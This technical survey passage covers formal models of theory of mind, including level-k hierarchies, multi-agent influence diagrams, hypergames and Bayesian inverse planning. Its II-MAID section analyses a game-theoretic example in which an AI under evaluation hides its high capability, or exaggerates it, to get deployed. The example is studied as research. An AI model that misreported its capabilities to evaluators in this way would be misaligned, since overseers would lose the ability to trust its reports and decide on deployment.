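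Suppose a level-2 agent starts with Gamma(2, 1) and sees its opponent play at levels 1, 0 and 1. The levels add up to 2 over three rounds, so the new distribution is Gamma(4, 4). A level-2 agent considers only levels 0 and 1, and the Poisson formula gives them weights of 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of λ | Gamma(2, 1) | Gamma(4, 4) |
| Mean of λ | 2 | 1 |
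| Weight on level 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Weight on level 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The agent takes a shortcut by putting only the mean of λ into the Poisson formula. A fully Bayesian agent would average over all possible values of λ, which would give weights of 1/2 and 1/2 before the three rounds and 5/9 and 4/9 after them.

The Poisson distribution also restricts what the agent can learn about a particular opponent. If the opponent plays at level 1 a thousand times in a row, the mean of λ settles at 1, but the agent still gives level 0 a weight of 1/2. The formula suits a population of players with different levels better than a single opponent with a fixed one.

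Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to construct the policies at each level. Both start with a level-0 policy, such as choosing at random. Some influence-diagram models of games also build best responses recursively.

In the first, an agent at level k + 1 assumes that all the others are at level k. Their policy is then fixed, so the agent can treat them as part of the environment and solve an ordinary MDP. It needs to compute these policies only once, because new evidence about λ does not change them.

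In the second, an agent at level k + 1 assumes that the others are spread over levels 0 to k, as in the cognitive hierarchy. The opponent's level is a hidden part of the state, which makes the problem a POMDP. To keep the problem computable, Zhu and colleagues use an approximation called QMDP. For each possible level of the opponent, the agent calculates how much reward each action would lead to if it knew that level. It then averages these values using its weights and picks the action with the highest average.

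For example, suppose one action is worth 9 against a level-0 opponent and 0 against a level-1 opponent, and a second action is worth 4 against either. With the weights before the update, the first action is worth 3 on average, so the agent chooses the second. With the updated weights, the first is worth 4.5, so the agent switches to it.

QMDP always produces an answer, but it evaluates actions as if the agent were about to learn the opponent's level whichever action it took, so it assigns no value to an action for helping the agent learn that level. The second method also takes more computation, because the agent has to solve the MDPs again whenever its estimate of λ changes.

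### What a level leaves out

Zhu and colleagues describe their framework as, to some extent, an instance of an I-POMDP that avoids the computability problems of I-POMDPs. It avoids them by leaving out most of what an I-POMDP represents. A level-2 agent has one kind of second-order belief, since it may expect its opponent to expect random behaviour, but the framework does not explicitly represent beliefs about what others believe about the state of the world.

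In the moved-key example, the framework has the same limitation as I-POMDP Lite. Its policies depend on the actual state, so if Ben wants the key and reasons at level 1 or above, he goes to the jar whether or not he looked through the window.

A modeller could try to get round this by making "look in the drawer" the rule for a level-0 Ben. If λ is 1/9, a level-2 Anna gives probability 0.9 to Ben being at level 0 and 0.1 to level 1, which matches her predictions in the story. But the model now represents a lack of information as a lack of reasoning. The creaking floorboard is not evidence about anyone's level of reasoning, so the Gamma update cannot use it. And if Ben does go to the drawer, Anna will conclude that he is a poor reasoner and expect him to play badly in other games too.

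The hierarchy has two further gaps. An agent never considers that an opponent might reason at its own level or above. Zhu and colleagues say that an agent may not know another's rewards, but it needs those rewards to work out the other's best response, and the belief update covers only reasoning levels.

Models of limited reasoning can include private information. Camerer and colleagues apply the cognitive hierarchy to a betting game with four equally likely states, A to D. Player I learns only whether the state is in {A, B} or {C, D}. Player II can identify A and D but cannot tell B from C. If both agree to bet, player I wins 32 in A and 20 in C, and loses 28 in B and 16 in D.

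Suppose player I learns that the state is A or B. If she reasons one step, she expects player II to bet at random, so she bets, because a gain of 32 is as likely as a loss of 28. If she reasons two steps, she realises that player II would usually refuse to bet in state A, so she refuses. With common knowledge of rationality, the two players would never both bet. In an experiment, 77% of the people in player I's role bet when they had this information. The cognitive hierarchy with λ = 1.5 predicts 46%, which is too low but closer than the equilibrium prediction.

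### Inferring a level from behaviour

The update also assumes that the agent can tell which level its opponent has just played. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that this requires players at different levels to choose different actions, which they do not do in many standard games.

Suppose that two players each claim some of ten identical items, and both get nothing if they claim more than ten in total. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player also claims six. An agent with a Gamma(2, 1) prior on λ that sees a claim of six cannot tell whether to record level 0 or level 2. Recording level 0 would lower the mean of λ from 2 to 1, while recording level 2 would leave it at 2. If level-0 players instead choose at random, any claim could come from one of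 them.

Zhang and Sarkar construct games in which the levels are distinguishable up to a certain depth. In one, five players in a ring choose numbers up to 20 and earn bonuses for particular differences from their neighbours' numbers. Levels 0 to 9 choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 chooses 20 again. Some repetition is unavoidable when there are finitely many actions.

They tested four language models on four such games. When the researchers described the opponent's level, three of the models chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, often reasoned one step too few. In another condition, the models had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past actions. Even when these actions were enough to identify the level reliably, accuracy was 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction and below 3%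 in a bargaining game. Distinguishable levels are necessary for this kind of inference, but they were not sufficient for these models to make it reliably.

Researchers can ask human players about their beliefs directly. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) collected people's strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and their beliefs about other people's strategies, and used both to classify a substantial fraction of the subjects as level 1 or level 2. Cognitive ability and experience predicted higher levels.

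A player's level may also change during a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that language models stay at one level throughout a repeated game, whereas people adjust as they see what others do.

Zhu and colleagues' paper contains no experiments, so their framework has not been tested against any of these difficulties. They promise results from systems in which people and robots share a space, but do not appear to have published any.

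### Whether deeper modelling pays

Camerer and colleagues measured how much more their subjects could have earned by predicting the other players better. Subjects who best responded to the cognitive hierarchy model's predictions would have gained between 17% and 71% of the possible improvement, depending on the set of games. Subjects who best responded to the equilibrium predictions would have gained at most 39%, and in one set they would have earned less than they actually did. Reasoning more steps can therefore raise a player's earnings, provided that the player does not expect everyone else to reason as many steps.

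De Weerd and colleagues studied the value of each additional order of theory of mind by simulating a negotiation game called Colored Trails. Three players start in the middle of a board of 25 coloured tiles, and each wants to reach a goal tile. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour. A player scores 50 points for reaching the goal or loses 10 for each tile they are short of it, and gets 5 for every unused chip. Two of the players, the allocator and the competitor, simultaneously offer to trade chips with the third, the responder, who accepts whichever offer is better for her or refuses both.

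A zero-order agent learns from experience how often the responder accepts each offer, without considering what anyone wants. A first-order agent also considers the responder's goal and predicts the competitor's offer by working out what it would do in the competitor's place. An agent of order k models the competitor as an agent of order k − 1. If this model predicts poorly, the agent relies on it less and may then act like an agent of a lower order.

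In one of de Weerd and colleagues' examples, a first-order allocator expects the competitor to make one of two offers with equal probability. The responder would refuse one of them, and the other would give her 55 points. If the allocator also offers her 55, he gains 75 if she accepts, but there is a one in four chance that she takes the competitor's offer, so his expected gain is 56.25. If he offers her 60, he gains 70 for certain, so he offers 60. A second-order agent in the competitor's position would foresee this and adjust its own offer.

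The simulations paired allocators and competitors of orders 0 to 4 in three environments. Each run had 1,000 practice games followed by one that counted, and the results are averages over 5,000 runs.

When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, theory of mind brought only small gains. Against a zero-order competitor, a zero-order allocator gained 14.8 points from negotiating and a first-order allocator gained 16.8. Higher orders added nothing against this competitor. Against competitors that also used theory of mind, second-order allocators did better than first-order ones, and third-order allocators did better still. The fourth order brought no significant further gain in any environment.

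When the goals changed from game to game, zero-order agents gained little and the advantage of first-order theory of mind was much larger. When everything changed, zero-order agents learned nothing useful, asked for all the responder's chips and gained 0, while a first-order allocator gained 22.0 against a zero-order competitor. Part of this difference arises because a zero-order agent keeps separate records for each of the 5²⁵ possible boards, so it cannot apply what it learned on one board to a similar one. An agent with a better learning method might do well without theory of mind.

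The responder received much of the benefit. On the unchanging board, two zero-order agents gained about 15 points each, and the responder gained 21.4. With two second-order agents, each agent gained only 14.4 points and the responder gained 28.1, because each agent had to offer her more to beat the other.

An earlier study by the same group found no such advantage from higher orders when two players took turns making offers on the same board. De Weerd and colleagues think this is partly because simple learners had more opportunity to discover good offers.

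These results concern strategic reasoning, not false beliefs about the world. All the players see the board, the chips, the goals and every past offer, and they learn from them in the same way. An agent therefore attributes to its competitor the same beliefs that it holds about which offers the responder will accept.

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, give their agents an explicit model of what another agent believes about the world. Active inference is a theory of perception and action, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent prefers actions that lead to the observations it wants and reduce its uncertainty. The agent with theory of mind keeps its own beliefs separate from those it attributes to the other agent. For example, Anna could represent both that the key is in the jar and that Ben believes it is in the drawer.

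To plan a step, the agent first predicts what the other agent will do, given the other's beliefs and goals. It then considers, for each action it could take itself, what both agents would observe and how those observations would change their beliefs. It repeats this for later steps and chooses the action with the best expected outcome overall.

Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a grid of nine cells. In the first task, two agents in opposite corners had to swap places. Without theory of mind, both moved to the centre, collided and got stuck. When one had theory of mind, it expected the other to take the direct route, so it went around. In the second task, both agents knew about the same apple. Without theory of mind, both went to it, but only one could eat it. With theory of mind, one agent looked elsewhere and found another apple.

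This is weak evidence that modelling beliefs helps. Pitliya and colleagues present illustrative runs without aggregate statistics, and the agent with theory of mind knows the other's goal in advance. Neither task depends on a false belief, and in the first, the ordinary agents expect each other to move at random. An agent that simply expected the other to head straight for its goal could avoid the collision too. The implementation supports only first-order theory of mind, so it could not represent Ben's belief about Anna's belief about him.

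### A shared space of beliefs

Tasha Kim instead proposes dropping the nesting altogether (in Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind for AI). Kim's method, Geometric Belief Spaces, represents all the agents' first-order beliefs together as a point in a low-dimensional space. At each update, every agent's beliefs move towards those of its nearest neighbours and towards what it has observed.

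In tests with up to 40 agents, the time Kim's method took per update grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The time for a method that nested beliefs two deep grew almost with the square of that number, and with 40 agents Kim's method was 17 times faster. Averaging the agents' beliefs was faster still and worked about as well in a search task. With 15 agents, averaging and Kim's method each succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 70% for the nested method. Each success rate comes from only ten trials, and Kim puts the margin of error at about 20 percentage points.

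When 40% of the observations were deliberately misleading, an average of 95% of the agents using Kim's method settled on the right option, compared with 76% under simple averaging. Most of this advantage seems to come from a rule that gives less weight to observations far from the group's average belief. Without this rule, the figure for Kim's method fell to 76%. Kim did not report how averaging would do with the same rule, or how the nested method handled misleading observations.

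The method does not record what the agents think about one another, and Kim leaves the extension to higher-order beliefs as an open question. In the moved-key example, Anna and Ben are both certain that the key is in the jar, so a space of first-order beliefs shows them in complete agreement. It cannot show that Anna will probably leave the key where Ben can take it because she thinks he is looking in the wrong place.

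## Influence diagrams for agents who disagree about the game

In most of the models so far, agents may be wrong about the state of the world or about how others reason, but they agree on what game they are playing. Influence diagrams, which describe decisions graphically, can also represent agents who disagree about the game, including who observes what and what each agent wants.

### A diagram that everyone knows

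An influence diagram is a graph of one agent's decision problem. In the early 2000s, Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended it to several agents by giving each decision and each payoff an owner. The result is a multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, with three kinds of node:

- A chance node is a variable that no agent controls, such as whether Ben looks through the window.
- A decision node is a choice that belongs to one agent, such as whether Anna leaves the key in the jar or pockets it.
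- A utility node is a payoff that belongs to one agent. An agent's total utility is the sum of its utility nodes.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node depends on the variable at the other end. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. If no link runs from "Ben looks" to Anna's decision, she chooses without knowing whether he looked.

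An agent's policy gives the probability of each choice for every combination of values the agent might observe. Once all the agents have policies, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model, from which one can calculate each agent's expected utility. Gal and Pfeffer (2014) explain in *Networks of Influence Diagrams* that any MAID can be redrawn as a game tree, but the tree may be exponentially larger.

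An agent in a MAID may not know the value of a variable, but the analysis normally assumes that the diagram itself is common knowledge, including which variables exist, how likely their values are, who observes them and what everyone wants. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption.

### An AI that misunderstands its test

In the paper's example, a human tests an AI agent and then decides whether to deploy it. The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its capability and reports it, truthfully or not. The human is testing the AI's honesty, but the AI thinks that the human is testing for dangerous capabilities and that this is common knowledge.

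| | Honesty test (real) | Capability test (imagined) |
|---|---|---|
| What the human observes | The AI's capability and its report | Only the report |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if the capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In the capability test, the human has to judge by the report alone. If the AI always reports low capability, the report carries no information, so the human still gives high capability a probability of 0.1. Deploying the AI is then worth

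0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4,

which is better than the 0 for not deploying it. (Deployment would stop being worthwhile if the probability of high capability were above 1/6.) If the human deploys the AI only when it reports low capability, the AI can do no better than always report that. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the imagined game. Honest reporting does not belong to any equilibrium there, because the human would reject an AI that reported high capability, and a highly capable AI would then do better to lie.

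In the real game, the human can see when the AI is hiding high capability and refuses to deploy it, because deployment would be worth −5. The AI expected a payoff of 1 every time, but its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, less than the 1 it would have earned by being honest.

Neither game explains this outcome on its own. If the AI understood the real game, it would report honestly. In the imagined game, the human could not check the report against the AI's capability.

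### Beliefs about diagrams

Foxabbott and colleagues represent the whole situation with an incomplete-information MAID, or II-MAID. It consists of a set of agents, a set of subjective MAIDs, and one member of that set that describes the actual situation. A subjective MAID S has two parts:

- a MAID, which describes a game;
- for each agent i, a probability distribution P(i, S) over the same set of subjective MAIDs.

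A coherence condition requires P(i, S) to assign probability 1 to the set of subjective MAIDs S′ for which P(i, S′) = P(i, S). An agent may therefore be wrong about the game or about other agents' beliefs, but not about its own beliefs.

The evaluation game needs only two subjective MAIDs, here called Real and Imagined:

| Subjective MAID | Game | The human is certain of | The AI is certain of |
|---|---|---|---|
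| Real | Honesty test | Real | Imagined |
| Imagined | Capability test | Imagined | Imagined |

These entries determine both agents' beliefs at every order. For example, we can work out what the human thinks the AI thinks the human believes, starting at Real. At Real, the human is certain of Real and the AI is certain of Imagined. At Imagined, both agents are certain of Imagined. The human therefore knows that the AI thinks the human believes this is a capability test. The AI also believes that the capability test is common knowledge, because all higher-order beliefs at Imagined also refer to Imagined.

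Type spaces use the same kind of circular reference, but here the basic facts are whole games. The moved-key example would need three subjective MAIDs, one for each world of the Kripke model, and Anna would assign probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 to the first two. In the abstract of a related paper, Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues explicitly present II-MAIDs as a way to capture theory of mind.

The evaluation game also has the moved key's problem with common priors. A common prior p would have to satisfy, for every agent i and every subjective MAID S′,

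p(S′) = Σ p(S) × P(i, S)(S′),

where the sum runs over all subjective MAIDs S. The AI gives Real a probability of 0 in both rows of the table, so p(Real) must be 0. The only solution gives probability 1 to Imagined and rules out the actual situation.

### Equilibria with irrational opponents

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that II-MAIDs are equivalent to extensive-form games (games drawn as trees) with incomplete information and no common prior, considered at the stage when each agent already knows its own beliefs. The proof converts each kind of model into the other while preserving every agent's expected payoff. An II-MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if it has finitely many subjective MAIDs, every variable has finitely many values, and agents remember everything they have observed and done.

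These equilibria can involve very strange expectations. A policy in an II-MAID covers every situation that could arise in any of the diagrams, including those the agent considers impossible. The human is certain that the honesty test is real, so what the human would do in the capability test doesn't affect the human's own expected utility, and that part of the policy can be anything in a Nash equilibrium. But the AI is certain that the capability test is real, so that is the only part of the human's policy that affects the AI's expected utility.

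In one equilibrium, the AI always reports low capability. The human deploys it in the honesty test only if its report is true, and would toss a coin to decide in the capability test. The AI expects a payoff of 0 whatever it reports, so always reporting low is a best response. It also expects the human to toss a coin for a payoff of 0.2, even though always deploying would yield 0.4. The example gives the AI no reason to think the human is that irrational. Foxabbott and colleagues conclude that Nash equilibrium violates common knowledge of rationality in this setting.

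If the human would ignore the report in the capability test, the AI has no reason to prefer one report to another. Every reporting policy, including complete honesty, is therefore part of some Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium gives no prediction about what the AI will report.

The earlier *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) avoids this by requiring sensible behaviour in every subjective game. It combines a modeller's version of the game with the versions that players may believe in. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, a player's strategy in each version must be a best response to the strategies the others use in that version. If the AI always reports low capability, this requirement rules out a human who tosses a coin in the capability test. Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists, even if the players' beliefs do not fit any common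 prior.

Their main example shows how a higher-order belief about the game can matter even when everyone knows the rules. Anna can stop, which gives both players 1, or continue. If she continues, Ben has two moves. One gives Anna 0 and Ben 2, and the other gives Anna 2 and Ben 3. Both players know about both moves, but Anna thinks there is a probability p that Ben has never thought of the better one. Her expected payoff from continuing is then at most 2(1 − p). If p is above one half, she stops, although both players know of a move that would have made them better off.

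In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) prove that in one-shot games without unawareness, this equilibrium is closely related to rationalizability, which describes what players might do if they have common belief in rationality. Foxabbott and colleagues define a similar concept for extensive-form games, called Bayesian equilibrium, which requires best responses in every possible state. They do not apply it to II-MAIDs because they assign it to an earlier stage, before agents learn their own beliefs. But the requirement does not depend on that stage, so a modeller could impose it on II-MAIDs directly.

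It would still leave more than one prediction. The capability test has another equilibrium in which the AI always reports high capability and the human deploys it only after that report. The report is again uninformative, so deploying the AI is still worth 0.4. An AI that expected this equilibrium would exaggerate its capability instead of hiding it.

### Recursive best response

Foxabbott and colleagues instead limit the depth of the belief hierarchy. At depth 0, an agent faces a MAID in which everyone else's policy is fixed, so the agent has an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, the agents have beliefs about subjective MAIDs of depth k − 1 or lower, at least one of which has depth k − 1.

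The solution method starts at the bottom level, where it works backwards from an agent's last decision to find the policy that maximises the agent's expected utility. It then replaces the agent's beliefs one level up with this policy. Each round reduces the depth by one, and after k rounds every agent in the actual game has a policy.

The evaluation game becomes a depth-3 model if the AI believes that the human expects honest reports, perhaps because the human does not think of the AI as pursuing goals:

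1. The AI works out what such a human would do in the capability test. The human would believe the report, so deploying would be worth 1 after a report of low capability and −5 after a report of high capability. The human would deploy the AI only if it reported low capability.
2. The AI's best response is to always report low capability. It expects the human to deploy it every time.
3. The human can reproduce this reasoning and so expects the AI to report low capability whatever the truth. In the honesty test, the human's best response is to deploy the AI only when its report is true.

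This gives the expected outcome, in which the AI hides high capability and the human refuses to deploy it. The method resembles level-k reasoning, except that agents at different levels may think they are playing different games.

As in level-k models, the result depends on the policy assumed at the bottom. Other assumptions about what the AI thinks the human expects lead to different predictions:

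| Reports the human expects, according to the AI | Human's best response in the capability test | AI's best response | How often the human deploys the AI in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | Deploy if the report is low | Always report low | 90% |
| Random | Always deploy | Any report | Depends on what the AI reports |
| Always false | Deploy if the report is high | Always report high | 10% |

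Honesty is a natural starting point in this example, but the formalism does not select it. Foxabbott and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their solution guarantees common knowledge of rationality, because agents are rational at each level the method solves but not at the bottom level. In the example, the AI believes that the human expects honest reports, although honesty would not be a best response for the AI in the capability test.

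The method also requires agents to be open-minded, meaning that for any observation an agent could make, the agent must give positive probability to at least one diagram that allows it. Otherwise, the method could not specify how the agent should respond.

The best-response formula is also incomplete, because it weights each diagram by the agent's original probability for it, regardless of how likely the agent's observations were in that diagram. After the floorboard creaks, for example, Anna would still use her original probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and leave the key in the jar, although Bayesian updating would lead her to pocket it. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the observations in that diagram would fix this. The evaluation game is unaffected because each agent in it is certain of a single diagram.

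### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams, or NIDs, are an older way to represent agents who have different models of a game. Each block in the network is a MAID that describes one mental model. Special chance nodes specify which block an agent thinks another agent is using to make a particular decision. Blocks can refer to one another in a cycle, so a small network can represent an infinite hierarchy of beliefs.

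In one example, two baseball managers decide simultaneously: Alice whether her runner should try to steal a base, and Bob whether to call a pitch that makes stealing harder. Bob is certain that the runner is slow but assigns probability 0.8 to Alice being certain that the runner is fast. The network has one block for each speed.

Foxabbott and colleagues say that NIDs assume a common prior, whereas II-MAIDs do not. Gal and Pfeffer say that NIDs can relax this assumption, and the baseball example supports them. No common prior fits this example, as with the moved key, because Bob gives probability 0.8 to Alice being certain of something false.

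A clearer difference is that NIDs can represent agents who do not follow their own best judgement. An agent may work out its best response in one block but act according to another. For example, Bob may foresee a 0.3 probability that he will give in to social pressure on the second pitch, and take this into account on the first. A NID equilibrium therefore specifies both what each agent should do and what it will do. Best responses are defined in every block, so agents expect irrational play only where the modeller has included it.

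A program can also use a NID to learn about an opponent during repeated play. Gal and Pfeffer built a rock-paper-scissors program that first predicts the opponent's next move from past moves. If it predicts rock, the opponent may play rock. But an opponent who expects the program to counter with paper will choose scissors, and one who expects it to counter scissors with rock will choose paper. Further steps of this reasoning repeat the same three moves. After each round, the program revises its estimate of how the opponent reasons.

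The program beat ten leading entrants from an earlier computer competition in matches of 3,000 rounds. However, Gal and Pfeffer had restricted the other programs to the last 100 rounds of history and stopped the competition winner from playing randomly when it was losing. Their own program used only the last four rounds.

Other graphical models take a single agent's point of view. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) contrasts MAIDs with interactive influence diagrams, the graphical counterpart of I-POMDPs. Interactive influence diagrams add a node containing possible models of the other agent. Influence diagrams without this node can also serve as mental models. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), Suryadi and Gmytrasiewicz used them in 1999 to model other agents' capabilities, beliefs and preferences.

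Foxabbott and colleagues say that II-MAIDs go further than I-POMDPs because agents can disagree about the structure of the game. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because an I-POMDP already lets an agent be wrong about another agent's observations and rewards, which is the mistake the AI makes about the human. II-MAIDs add a description of the actual game alongside each agent's view of it.

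### Hypergames

Hypergame theory deals with similar disagreements. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, trace it to work by Bennett in 1977. Each player has a perceived game, which may leave out other players or actions, or get other players' preferences wrong. For example, one rock-paper-scissors player might not know that scissors is allowed. In a second-level hypergame, players also have beliefs about the games the others perceive, and a third level adds beliefs about those beliefs.

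The basic theory ranks outcomes by preference and does not assign probabilities to perceived games, so it cannot represent Anna's 0.9. A later version adds numerical weights for a player's beliefs about the opponent's strategy. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies and found that practical applications often simplify the theory. They also found no formal language designed for specifying hypergames and suggested creating one by borrowing from epistemic logic.

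### Where the diagrams come from

II-MAIDs can represent a mistaken view of the game precisely, but the modeller has to know what the mistake is. In the evaluation game, the modeller specifies that the AI has confused one test with another. Foxabbott and colleagues hope that II-MAIDs will help with eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even if it represents the world differently from its users. The formalism could describe such an AI's beliefs but does not provide a way to discover them.

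It also does not focus on how beliefs change from one encounter to the next. Suppose the AI has high capability, reports low capability and learns that the human has refused to deploy it. The AI had given this outcome probability 0, so Bayes' rule does not define its new beliefs. If it had instead given the real game a probability of 0.01, it would still have lied the first time, because hiding high capability is the better choice as long as that probability is below one half. But a single refusal would have convinced it that the human was testing its honesty.

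## Definitions drawn from cognitive science

A modeller must already know what an agent believes to describe those beliefs in an influence diagram. Cognitive scientists start with the problem of inferring beliefs, which people solve every day when they explain what someone is doing. The best-known formal account is Bayesian theory of mind. It assumes that an observer has a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and uses Bayes' rule with that model to infer someone's beliefs and desires from their actions.

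### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with goals. Their observer assumes that an agent sees everything relevant and takes a fairly efficient route to its goal. The observer then applies the formula

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the observer's prior. The factor before it comes from solving an MDP for each possible goal. Real agents take detours, so the planner is not perfect. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), a rule known as softmax. The higher β is, the more reliably the agent picks the best action.

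Baker and colleagues ran three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 participants, who watched an agent move through simple mazes. In the first, people rated which of three marked goals the agent was pursuing. In the second, they saw the path first and then rated which goal the agent had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, they saw several complete paths and predicted the agent's route from a new starting point. The researchers compared these judgements with those of four model observers, and found the following correlations:

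| What the observer assumes about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal. | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change. | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may stop somewhere on the way to its goal. | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| It wants whatever it last moved towards. | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last observer uses a rule of thumb that ignores everything except the agent's latest step. It did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because their predictions usually match. They differ when, for example, the agent walks round a wall that has a gap in it. People then thought the agent was less likely to be heading for a goal just beyond the gap, since it would have gone through the gap, but the rule of thumb misses this evidence.

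No single set of assumptions did best in all three experiments. The results therefore support inverse planning in general more strongly than any particular account of what people assume about goals.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

An observer who assumes that the agent sees everything cannot attribute a false belief to it. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) therefore replaces the MDP with a POMDP. The observer infers both the agent's beliefs, which change as it looks around, and its reward function, which represents its desires.

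In their experiment, a hungry student walks around a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. The student can see a Korean truck in the nearer spot, walks past it to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had hoped to find the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the scene.

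The example of the moved key shows how the calculation works. Suppose everyone knows that the jar also contains biscuits. Carol saw Anna move the key to the jar, and gives probability 0.1 to Ben having seen it too. She thinks he is equally likely to want the key or a biscuit. Getting what he wants has utility 2.2 for him, and β is 1. He goes where he expects to find it with probability e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + e^0) = 0.9, and to the other place with probability 0.1. Carol sees him walk to the jar.

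| Where Ben thinks the key is | What he wants | Prior | Probability of going to the jar | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | Key | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Jar | Biscuit | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Drawer | Key | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| Drawer | Biscuit | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

Carol's probability that Ben wants a biscuit rises from 0.5 to 0.83, but her probability that he knows where the key is rises only from 0.1 to 0.17. If she had known that he wanted the key, the second probability would have risen to 0.5, or to 0.9 with β = 2. How much an observer can infer about someone's beliefs from an action depends on what the observer knows about that person's desires and on how reliably the person acts on them.

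In the food-truck experiment, too, the model predicted people's judgements about desires better than their judgements about beliefs. Baker and colleagues compared it with two simpler models:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| The student knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| The student never updates beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 |

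These figures come from 16 people and 54 of the 78 trials. The researchers left out the trials that stopped partway along the path, because many participants found them confusing.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, added what the agent perceives. For a single action, the observer's conclusion is

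An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer an agent's beliefs, desires, percepts and situation from its action: P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percepts, old belief) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation). The first three factors on the right describe how the agent chooses an action given its new belief and desires, how it updates its old belief from its percepts, and how its percepts depend on the situation. The last factor is the observer's prior over the agent's old belief, its desires and the situation.

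An observer can also use this formula to learn about the world from someone else's behaviour. If the student goes behind the building and does not come back, there is probably a truck there, and the student probably prefers it to the Korean one.

### An observer outside the scene

The standard model has one observer and one target, and the target does not model the observer. Baker and colleagues describe it as a special case of an I-POMDP, in which a level-1 observer models a level-0 agent. The observer's beliefs go no higher than second order.

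Ben could use this model to infer from Anna's movements that she believes the key is in the jar, but not that she thinks he believes the key is in the drawer. A modeller could add "Ben is at the window" to the facts that Anna is unsure about, but her beliefs would still be about Ben's position and not about his beliefs. The model also assumes that the target acts as if nobody were interpreting its behaviour. If Anna knew that Ben was watching, she could pretend to put the key in the jar, and an observer using this model would be deceived.

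Some versions involve several agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people recognise that one agent is helping or hindering another, for instance one trying to get up a hill. The observer inverts a multi-agent MDP in which one agent's goal can depend on another's. Like I-POMDP Lite, this version cannot represent false beliefs about the state. The 2011 model can represent them, but its observer reasons about only one agent. Baker and colleagues note that the 2011 model is closely related to Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling's method for tracking infinitely nested beliefs, restricted to one agent reasoning about another.

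### A programming language for models of minds

Psychologists disagree about how people attribute beliefs to others. According to theory-theory, people have something like a scientific theory of the mind, in which beliefs and desires are unobservable causes of behaviour, and children revise this theory as they grow up. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model. They imagine being in the other person's position, with that person's beliefs and desires, and work out what they would then do.

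In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) start from theory-theory and ask what kind of mathematical object a theory of mind could be. They argue that it cannot be a model like the food-truck model, because that describes only one situation, just as a circuit diagram describes one circuit rather than electromagnetism in general.

Their first candidate for a more general object is a Bayesian network, a graph that shows how variables influence one another. A single network has a fixed number of variables, so it cannot cover situations with different numbers of agents. It also cannot represent inference about inference, such as Zoe working out what Ali has worked out. Programs that manipulate probabilities can represent such inference, but each program still describes only one situation.

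Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is a domain-specific language, meaning a programming language designed for one kind of task. Their example is memo, an existing language for modelling social reasoning. Its basic statements include "chooses", "knows", "wants", "observes" and "thinks". A "thinks" statement contains a smaller model, which may contain further "thinks" statements, to any depth. In outline, the belief that Ben has about Anna in the story of the moved key would look like this:

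- Ben thinks:
  - Anna thinks:
    - Ben looked, with probability 0.1;
    - Ben thinks the key is where he last saw it.

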